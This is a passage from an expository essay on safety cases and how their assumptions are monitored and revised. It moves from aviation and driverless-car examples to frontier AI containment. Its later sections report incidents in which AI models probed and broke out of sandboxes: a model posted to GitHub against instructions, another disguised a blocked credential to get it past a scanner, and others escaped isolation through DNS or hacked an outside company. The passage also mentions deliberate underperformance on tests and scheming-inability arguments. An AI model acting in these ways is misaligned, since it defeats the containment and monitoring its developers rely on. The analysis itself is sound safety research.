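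Leveson also lists as failed assumptions that more than one controller would be on duty at Überlingen and that the pilots would be trained to follow TCAS over a controller. Both assumptions had been false for some time before the accident, and apparently nobody was making sure that the training took place.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem by itself. NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle just before the loss of Columbia, and Leveson reports that none of them helped predict it. By contrast, Dokas and colleagues used a method based on Leveson's work to look for warning signs at a drinking water plant. They identified 43, of which 37 were new to the plant, and its managers adopted 14. This suggests that a structured search finds signs that experienced staff aren't watching, although it doesn't show that the plant became safer.

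An engineer can also start from possible objections, working out which events in operation would challenge each claim and then monitoring for those events. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains how Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do this.

### Thresholds for driverless cars

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to attach *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measure of how smoothly a car corners is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

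Some violations can be detected only with data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, an incident in one car proves little. The developer has to compare the number of incidents with the distance all its cars have driven.

An SPI can also stay within its threshold while the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list other ways in which the method can fail. A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late for anyone to act. UL 4600 requires developers to use *leading* indicators, such as how often a fail-safe activates unexpectedly, and not only *lagging* ones, such as the number of crashes.

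Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the safety performance indicators (SPIs) themselves. One of their "meta-SPIs" detects losses that occur even though no lower-level SPI was violated, which shows that the developer was monitoring the wrong things.

After a violation, the developer may slow its cars down, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. But *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) expects that engineers will respond to many violations during early commercial service by adjusting the assumptions behind an SPI, or its threshold, without changing the argument's structure. This is reasonable if the original threshold was a guess, but it can also disable the warning. Before the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. Leveson writes that staff raised the threshold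 of the high-temperature alarm to match, so it could no longer give early warning. Reviewers should therefore treat a new threshold as a change to the argument.

### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed connecting such monitoring directly to changes in the argument. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai developed the idea to deal with *practical drift*, in which staff relax one safeguard after another to get more out of a system. Nobody notices that the risk is rising because no accident follows.

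In one example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position. A safeguard is meant to disconnect the network when the network goes wrong. In 32 imagined tests, the safeguard works 24 times, or 75% of the time. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the network is disconnected, and the safeguard works in only 6 of the next 10 taxi operations. Combining both sets of results gives a new estimate of how often the safeguard works: (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or about 71%.

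Denney and Pai also update their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. With the new estimate, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by 49%, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the same official category, so a reviewer who looked only at categories would see no change. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure. This is above the permitted level, even though there may not have been an accident yet.

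The example also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Denney and Pai allow two failures of the safeguard in ten operations. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed this limit in about 47% of samples of ten operations. Engineers who received so many false alarms might soon ignore them, as the train drivers did.

More recent methods adjust confidence gradually. The subjective logic method raises or lowers confidence in a claim as evidence arrives, so one bad result doesn't necessarily refute the claim. *CUBICS* (2026) adds that a monitor may leave it uncertain which conditions apply, such as whether it is raining. A monitor for C1, which limits the case to daytime visual flight, would have this problem at dusk.

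### An indicator for A1

Some crews will break the right-of-way rule, so the operator of X first has to decide how often A1 may fail. Suppose it weakens G1 to the claim that a collision is very unlikely, and calculates that it can tolerate breaches in 1% of encounters. The indicator might then be:

| Part | Entry for A1 |
|---|---|
| Metric | Encounters in which the other aircraft broke the rule, according to radar tracks |
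| Exposure | X's last 300 converging encounters |
| Check | Every month, by the head of flight safety |
| OK | 0 to 3 breaches |
| Warning | 4 to 6 breaches: examine each one within a week |
| Danger | 7 or more breaches: suspend flights on the route and revise the argument |

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) uses these three levels, which let an operator investigate a problem before it has to stop flying. The number of encounters is needed because three breaches would be alarming in 30 encounters but not in 3,000.

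If other aircraft break the rule in exactly 1% of encounters, the count will reach seven by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 3%, the count will reach seven about 80% of the time. But if the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is about 39%, so the operator would probably miss the change. A lower threshold would detect the change more often but would also cause more false alarms.

This indicator is also slow. At two encounters a week, X will take almost three years to reach 300 encounters. The operator should therefore add a leading indicator, such as any application to fly uncrewed aircraft within ten nautical miles of the route. Someone can check for applications every week and act before the first flight.

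### Assumptions that nobody can monitor

Some events are too rare for an operator to estimate their frequency by counting them. To be 95% confident that X collides less than once in a million flights, the operator would need about three million flights without a collision, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 flights a year. Denney and Pai accept that such rare events raise doubts about their calculations, and suggest that comparing the current risk with the original estimate may be more credible than relying on either figure alone.

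Monitoring may miss a failed assumption if it relies on that same assumption. For example, the collision-avoidance system TCAS doesn't display aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that identifies an aircraft and reports its height. An operator can't use TCAS records to check that every aircraft has a working transponder, because any aircraft without one would be missing from the records. The operator would need another source, such as ground radar that detects radio waves reflected off aircraft.

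Past behaviour is also weak evidence of what people will deliberately choose to do. If the operator assumes that nobody will try to attack X, ten years without an attack don't rule out a future one.

People can only set thresholds for assumptions they have thought of. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines formal modelling with a driving simulator to try to find flawed assumptions about a system's surroundings before the system enters service. The method is a proof of concept, and the paper illustrates it with a car's door locks.

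If an assumption can't be monitored, the operator can make the argument depend less on it. For example, if X flies higher than a certain type of drone can climb, the argument no longer depends on that drone giving way.

### Five steps from a challenge to a repair

Once someone has noticed a problem, Kelly and McDermid's process has five steps:

1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case.
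2. Express the challenge in terms of particular GSN elements.
3. Use the diagram to trace what the challenge affects.
4. Decide how to recover.
5. Repair the damaged argument.

They call steps 1 to 3 the damage phase and steps 4 and 5 the recovery phase. If a repair damages another part of the argument, the engineer returns to step 2.

In step 2, the engineer looks for the requirement, evidence or context that no longer matches the world, and marks it with a cross. Kelly and McDermid use the cross only to show that someone needs to check the element, whereas in version 3 of GSN it means that the element has been defeated.

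### How far a change spreads

In step 3, the engineer follows two rules. If a goal, strategy or solution changes, the engineer checks its context, the elements it supports and the elements that support it. If a context element or assumption changes, the engineer checks every element it is attached to and every lower element that inherits it, then applies the first rule to each of these elements.

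A change in context spreads so far because it affects the meaning of claims whose wording stays the same. Suppose the operator changes C1 to allow night flights. G2 still reads "X gives way when Y is on its right", but it now covers night flights too. If the crew check records in Sn2 all come from daytime flights, they no longer fully support G3. An engineer who only compared the old and new text would miss both problems.

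Kelly and McDermid treat justifications the same way as context. Since justifications are local in version 3 of GSN, an engineer who changes one now needs to start with only the goal or strategy attached to it.

The rules are deliberately pessimistic, since they identify everything that a change *might* affect. An engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each "no impact" decision. Otherwise, a later reviewer can't tell whether the engineer considered an element or forgot it.

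In step 4, the engineer considers whether to weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The engineer may also have to change the system. In step 5, the engineer starts with the highest damaged claim and works down to the evidence, because working upwards could waste effort on evidence for a claim that then has to change.

### A reactor that must respond within five seconds

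Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the process on a computer-based control system for a nuclear reactor. The system must respond in less than five seconds. Two kinds of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program's slowest path gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest response measured in tests is 2.4 seconds.

Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tool's results are a solution in the diagram, so the challenge starts with them and moves up through the claim of 2.7 seconds to the five-second limit. It stops there because the test result still supports the limit, with 2.6 seconds to spare.

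The engineers could accept the damage, postpone the repair, replace the analysis with a different argument, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid consider the last option probably the most effective. While choosing, the engineers also notice that the new analysis would still depend on the assumption that the tool uses the right time for each computer instruction. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would change the claim of 2.7 seconds and keep the five-second limit.

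The example illustrates two ways of making an argument more resistant to change. One is a safety margin, where the evidence shows more than the claim requires. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above. The other is diverse evidence, where each item is enough to support the claim by itself.

In the reactor example, however, the test can't fully replace the analysis, because it measures only the situations that someone thought to try, while the analysis is supposed to cover the slowest possible path. The large margin makes this less worrying, but the argument is still weaker without the analysis. A new version of the control program would also cast doubt on both results, so evidence can be diverse with respect to one change but not another.

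Kelly and McDermid acknowledge two main limits. The diagram must correspond to the actual safety case documents, and it shows only some of the dependencies. For example, a table of component failures may supply the numbers for a fault tree even though no arrow connects them. If the table changes, someone must already know that the fault tree needs updating before they can use the diagram.

Step 1 is another weakness because Kelly and McDermid rely on routine monitoring and incident reports to reveal challenges. A driver who cancels an alarm by reflex has no incident to report until a train passes a signal where it should have stopped.

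### Uncrewed aircraft on X's route

Suppose the aviation authority permits a survey company to fly uncrewed aircraft across X's route from 1 June. The uncrewed aircraft fly long straight lines at 50 knots, turn sharply at the end of each, and do not respond to other aircraft. The permit exempts them from the right-of-way rule.

The operator finds the permit in April during its weekly check. The breach count is still in the OK range and would stay there until at least June, so without the leading indicator the operator would learn of the change only from its first encounters.

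In step 2, the operator puts a cross on A1, because these aircraft don't follow the rule. It also crosses A2, because they have no crew aboard to see X, and J1, because the rule no longer binds every aircraft that X may meet. From these three elements, the challenge spreads to the whole diagram:

| Element | How the challenge reaches it | What the operator finds |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, J1 | Directly | False for the survey aircraft |
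| S1 | A1, A2 and J1 are attached to it | The strategy fails when Y is a survey aircraft on X's left |
| G2 | Inherits A1 and A2 | X can give way only if its crew sees a small aircraft in time |
| G3 | Inherits A1 and A2 | True, but holding course can now cause a collision |
| Sn1 | Supports G2 | Every simulated Y follows the rule |
| Sn2 | Supports G3 | Accurate, but shows that crews do something dangerous |
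| G1 | S1 supports it | Unsupported for the survey aircraft |
| C1 | Attached to G1 | No impact: X still flies only by day |
| C2 | Attached to G1 | No impact here, but the separate argument for head-on encounters needs the same check |

An engineer has to check all 11 elements, and only two turn out to be unaffected within this argument. In a case with hundreds of elements, the engineer could probably dismiss a much larger proportion but would spend much more time doing so.

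G3 is the most dangerous entry because nothing in it indicates a problem. An auditor would find the goal true and its evidence accurate, but X's crews are reliably doing what the old argument required.

### Narrow C1, add evidence or replace S1?

| Recovery | What changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow C1 | The case excludes airspace where survey aircraft operate | X stays out of that airspace, and the survey aircraft stay in it |
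| Add evidence | Trials measure how early X's crews see the survey aircraft | The results being good enough |
| Replace S1 | X stops relying on Y to give way | Detecting Y early, and Y not turning at the last moment |

Narrowing C1 is quickest, because the existing goals and evidence remain valid for the flights that the case still covers. But X's aircraft must also fly around the survey area, because narrowing the claim does not itself remove the danger. The operator should add a goal that X stays outside the area, supported by dispatch records, and an indicator for survey aircraft that stray. Diemert mentions a proposal to count how often drones cross their permitted boundary. At 50 knots, a stray aircraft covers a nautical mile in 72 seconds, so X has to keep some distance from the boundary.

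A1 is false for these aircraft, so more evidence can't support it. The operator could still run trials to find out how far away its own crews notice a survey aircraft. Suppose they typically notice it at 600 metres. If X is flying at 100 knots and the tracks cross at right angles, that leaves about ten seconds before a collision, which is too little for a safe turn. The trials would be worth the money, but they would show that the operator needs a different argument.

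A replacement for S1 can use the 20-second limit from the earlier reconstruction of A1. After that limit, X turns away unless Y has begun to give way, so X's crew doesn't have to work out whether Y has a pilot. The new rule also answers the gliding instructor's challenge to A1, because X now avoids a glider that rightly holds its course.

The new strategy still assumes that Y begins no manoeuvre in the last 20 seconds. Leveson recorded much the same assumption for TCAS. The assumption would be false at the end of every survey line, so the operator needs the survey company to agree that Y will turn well away from X's route.

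The best plan combines two of these options. The operator narrows C1 and reroutes X before 1 June, which makes the flight longer, then replaces S1 and returns to the direct route once it has the evidence.

### Repairing the argument from the top

The operator now works downwards:

1. **G1** keeps its wording.
2. **S1** becomes S2: "Argument over X's conduct, without relying on Y to give way".
3. **A1** becomes A3: "Y begins no manoeuvre in the last 20 seconds before the crossing point".
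4. **A2** shrinks to X's own crew and to aircraft with a pilot: "X's crew sees every crewed aircraft in time to act".
5. **J1** becomes J2: "The rule requires X to hold its course at first, and allows it to act to avoid a collision".
6. **G2** stays the same.
7. **G3** gains the 20-second limit.
8. **G5** is new: "X's crew knows of every uncrewed aircraft at least 40 seconds before the crossing point".
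9. **Sn1** needs new simulations, including ones in which Y never gives way.
10. **Sn2** needs new crew checks, because crews trained to hold their course now have to stop doing so in time.
11. **Sn3** is new and contains tests of a receiver that displays the survey aircraft.

G5 adds another assumption, A4, that every uncrewed aircraft transmits its position. The operator also has to check the repair for side effects, as with any recovery. X will now turn away from some crewed aircraft whose pilots were about to give way late, so the new simulations should measure how often both aircraft turn.

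The indicators have to change too. Counting failures to give way is still useful, but the operator should also count late manoeuvres, because the argument now depends on them. UL 4600 similarly has developers consider whether a software update requires new safety performance indicators (SPIs).

### What tools can trace and what engineers must decide

Kelly and McDermid built their rules into a program called the Safety Argument Manager. It prompts the engineer to consider each element that a change might affect, and the engineer decides which paths to follow. They found such a tool vital for all but trivially simple arguments. Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues later developed a way to identify the areas of a safety case that a system change affects (*Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*, 2019).

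More recent tools make the argument readable by software. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates GSN into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of elements and relations that programs can search. The paper warns that a poorly maintained safety case can create false confidence. The ontology's documentation (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides labels for elements that are valid, in doubt or defeated. Because the relations are searchable, a program can quickly list everything below A1, but somebody first has to decide that A1 is in doubt.

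Software can also check some decompositions after a change. One template in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) splits a claim about every member of a set into claims about smaller sets. The split is valid if the smaller sets together cover the original, and a program may be able to prove that they do. Such a check could find the gap in S1 for an aircraft directly ahead, but not the problem with the survey aircraft, because they are on X's left or right like any others.

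Other tools deal with the evidence. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) selects the sufficient set of evidence that requires the fewest resources after a software change. The user must specify which evidence still applies, which is the difficult question for Sn1. Diemert describes ENTRUST, a method for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. It automatically generates new proof that each configuration meets its requirements and inserts the results into a prepared argument. However, it doesn't use the argument to monitor the system's surroundings.

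Denney and Pai's tool, AdvoCATE, displays indicators in green or red and links them to the goals and assumptions they concern. Denney and Pai expect to automate some of the resulting changes and leave others to people. Updating the structure of an argument automatically is still difficult, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it among the obstacles to dynamic safety cases for AI.

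With any of these tools, someone still has to connect an event to a statement in the argument. A current language model could probably read every new flight permit and pick out those that affect A1, if the operator has written A1 down. The operator would still have to decide whether the added safety justifies a longer route, and who should explain the delay to the passengers.

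## How do the safety cases of frontier AI developers state and revise their assumptions?

X's operator learned from the survey aircraft's permit, several weeks in advance, that A1 would fail. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often get no such warning. They replace their models every few months and mostly find out what a new one can do by testing it.

### From test results to safety cases

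In 2024 two papers proposed that AI developers write safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- inability: the model can't cause the harm, even without safeguards;
- control: the model can't cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place;
- trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but consistently behaves well;
- deference: AI advisers that people have reason to trust judge the model safe.

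The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, gave a safety case four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. Most contextual assumptions belong in the scope. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that developers' existing safety policies relied on an unwritten inability argument, since the companies tested models for dangerous capabilities and released those that lacked them.

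Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that both papers appealed to the record of safety cases in other industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account.

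### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the unwritten argument for one type of harm. Their top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. They use Claims-Argument-Evidence, so the conditions on each step go into side claims. The decomposition has four steps:

1. Cyber risk consists of conventional attacks and novel ones.
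2. Conventional attacks divide into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
3. Proxy tasks stand in for each risk model. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.
4. Test results stand in for ability at the proxy tasks. The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

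The steps turn a claim about the world into a claim about a score, and each depends on assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it appears | Does the developer have to support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks | Side claim | No |
| The developer chose the right risk models | Side claim | Yes, for instance with outside validation |
| Good tasks and good pass marks are enough to make the proxy adequate | Side claim | No |
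| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Side claim | Yes |
| Testers can underestimate a model only through weak technique or because it underperforms on purpose | Side claim | No |
| Several acceptable cyber risks add up to an acceptable one | Footnote | No |
| Novel attacks do harm slowly enough for the developer to react | Defeater | Yes, but the template leaves the answer open |
| The developer would withdraw a profitable model | Defeater | Yes, but the template leaves the answer open |
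| The attacker is a person whom the model assists | Definition of the risk models; alternatives left to future research | No |

The template labels three of these as assumptions without evidence. The assumption about conventional and novel attacks is harmless, because "novel" just means "not conventional". The assumption about how testers can underestimate a model is a claim about the world that a critic could dispute. For example, many copies of a model working together might succeed where the single copy in the test failed.

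Testers' effort is the best documented of these conditions. To account for the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, train it on examples and keep trying until no known method is expected to bring a large improvement. But a nation state may have better training examples than the testers, and attackers have reason to hide their methods. Goemans and colleagues record both problems as defeaters in their template and suggest setting the pass marks conservatively. A developer that does so still assumes that attackers are not far ahead of its testers.

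An inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards, but the template's claim about novel attacks depends on them. Testers can't set a task for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template supports this claim with three kinds of evidence: the developer monitors for new attacks, has a protocol for revising the safety case when the context changes, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Such an argument would have had to state the assumptions that harm comes slowly and that the company will act against its commercial interests. Neither is guaranteed, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

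### Dynamic safety cases and the BIG argument

In December 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for keeping such cases up to date and demonstrated it on this cyber template. It uses safety performance indicators and arguments that software can partly check, both ideas taken from driverless cars. When new test results or reports of attacks contradict a claim, the system identifies the parts of the case that need attention, and people decide how to revise them. Cârlan and colleagues stressed that the first version of a case still has to be right, especially for severe risks. An indicator for the non-expert's test scores, for instance, would not show that human attackers no longer need to take part in an attack.

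In March 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a wider argument, called BIG. It is *balanced* (weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns), *integrated* (joining the social and technical sides) and *grounded* in established safety practice. It covers the whole system in its setting, whether the AI is narrow or general-purpose. A hospital using a frontier model would therefore have to include its staff and patients in the argument, as well as the model's test scores.

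In 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan continued this criticism, arguing that AI developers mostly claim a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also run tests, but they base their claim that an aircraft is safe on the decisions they made throughout its design. A safety case that starts at deployment leaves out choices such as how the developer trained the model, and gives reviewers nothing to examine while they could still influence those choices.

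OpenAI moved toward safety cases in September 2026, mainly because its models had begun causing incidents before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" rather than something it already has.

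### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a complete argument that one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that causing such harm would require both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Tests support the claim that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

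Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and some of its own doubts, but found that much of the context was missing:

- The case doesn't define "severe harm".
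- It doesn't specify whether the "AI model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- It covers "internal deployment", which might mean one research team or a company with about 185,000 employees.
- It doesn't say what behaviour would make it invalid.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, which Google DeepMind uses to argue that a model needs exceptional stealth. They cite two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

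Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Such accidents show that someone with the right access can cause great damage through one change that colleagues accept, although they don't show that a saboteur could do the same on purpose. The premise therefore needs more evidence than the short paragraph Google DeepMind gives it.

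Google DeepMind revises its conclusions mainly through regular testing. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it builds before the next test will too. The company states this assumption in writing, but it is also trying to build models that would make it false, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it as research.

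Anthropic publishes risk reports about sabotage by its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic put the first review on its website, so readers can compare the company's argument with an outsider's objections. But METR, unlike a regulator, can't stop a release if it finds Anthropic's answer to its objections unsatisfactory.

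### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI described its approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out three stages with different safeguards. The last column below adds what the argument at each stage has to assume:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | What the argument assumes |
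|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | The model can't cross the boundary, or monitors notice in time |
| Internal | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The model behaves at work as it did in tests |
| External | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Few attackers get past the classifiers, and investigators find them in time |

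Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend, and a classifier is a program that detects dangerous requests or actions. When the model moves from research to internal use, it gains access to the internet and to the company's messages and source code, so evidence about its isolation no longer does much to show that it is safe. OpenAI therefore requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move, which makes a change of context a trigger for revision.

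Capability thresholds are another trigger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

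Incidents also lead to revisions. OpenAI investigates any failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose that the company disclose such a failure. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release. Other outsiders can read the published reports and object, but the company is not obliged to reply.

### A model that did not give up

One of OpenAI's assumptions became apparent in the first half of 2026, when staff were using a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they hit a restriction in their sandbox (the closed environment in which they run), so in effect the sandbox had only needed to contain models that didn't keep trying to get past its restrictions.

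OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model that often kept trying when it was blocked. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

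OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, because each action could look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

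The replay is good evidence about the failures staff already knew about. OpenAI writes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and two further incidents soon supported this.

### September 2026: a research model reaches the internet

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its requirements and paused some training in August, but another research model found a gap on 20 September.

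The model was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It was supposed to have no open internet connection, but its environment could still use DNS, the system that translates names such as "example.com" into network addresses. The model used DNS to send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The job should then have stopped automatically, but it ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

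OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Written as a safety argument, the containment had relied on at least three assumptions, and the company changed something about each:

| Assumption | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| DNS can't carry messages to the outside | The model used it to reach a chatbot | Frontier training now runs offline, behind three layers of isolation |
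| An alert stops the job | The automatic stop failed | A central system, Control Room, can stop a model's output without relying on each researcher's program |
| If the automatic stop fails, a person will act quickly | The job ran for another two and a half hours | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order |

The models' output is also designed to stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order. If detection took 15 minutes again, the model would have access for more than 15 minutes, so the monitor's speed matters far more than the 35 seconds.

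OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving model training to an offline environment. Like the operator of X flying around the survey area, the company narrowed the context, so it no longer has to argue that a model with live internet access will behave during training. As with X, the problem returns when the context widens. A model trained offline will meet the real internet when staff begin to use it, and good behaviour in an imitation of the internet is only indirect evidence of how it will behave on the real one.

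The new argument has a demanding assumption of its own, that no single flaw lets a model through all three layers. OpenAI tests this by having its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Engineers can use these results to close each gap, but the results can't show that no gaps remain. They also depend on the attacking models trying as hard as a model trying to escape would, and reporting everything they find.

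### What the cases assume about other AI agents

The chatbot that answered questions from outside was another AI system, and OpenAI had no more control over it than X's operator has over Y's crew. Developers' safety cases have included little about such agents. Goemans and colleagues left AI systems that attack without human direction to later research, calling them speculative. Google DeepMind has written about risks from interactions among many AI systems, but Barrett and colleagues found that the company's September 2025 framework did not cover these risks.

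The incidents of 2026 suggest several assumptions that developers should now write down:

- **Separate agents can't communicate.** In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an internal service for software packages as a message board.
- **Other developers' models won't act on this model's output.** OpenAI soon withdrew the results that its model had posted on GitHub. By then others had read them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had built on them in its own entry for the same competition.
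- **A result for one agent holds for many.** OpenAI has used a team of 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem. A test of one agent is weak evidence about what such a team can do.
- **Copies of a model make independent mistakes.** This matters if one copy checks another's work.

The last assumption resembles the one behind Ariane 5's backup unit. Barrett and colleagues object that Google DeepMind's comparison of models with human employees relies on it. A hundred copies of one model might all make the same mistake at once, which a hundred employees are unlikely to do. AI systems also work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to review.

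A developer can test whether its own agents can communicate, as OpenAI now does, but not how every outside model will respond to what those agents publish. For outside models, it needs a rule like X's repaired one, which doesn't rely on Y to yield. Keeping a research model offline is one such rule, but it can't apply once customers are using the model.

### Zero Energy: a network that stopped being too hard

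An inability claim can also fail because a company trains a better model. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a clear example. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that it asks models to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

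The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December the institute published these results for three OpenAI models, with the run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026):

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
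| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

No human helped the models. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

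Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack through the public version of the model. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't establish that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-defended company.

For an inability claim, however, turning the safeguards off is correct, because the claim is that the model couldn't do the harm even without them. The other two conditions, a head start and nobody watching, would have made a failure more convincing, since a model that can't break in with those advantages is unlikely to break in without them. After a success, a developer could still claim that its model can't break into a *defended* network, but it would then need evidence of how well the defenders do their job.

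### How long does an inability claim last?

The result does not contradict the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy, but that claim covers only one model, one network and one level of effort by the testers. Even for Sol, the claim is weaker than it sounds, because a model that fails all 12 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An attacker whose model succeeds only one time in ten has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts.

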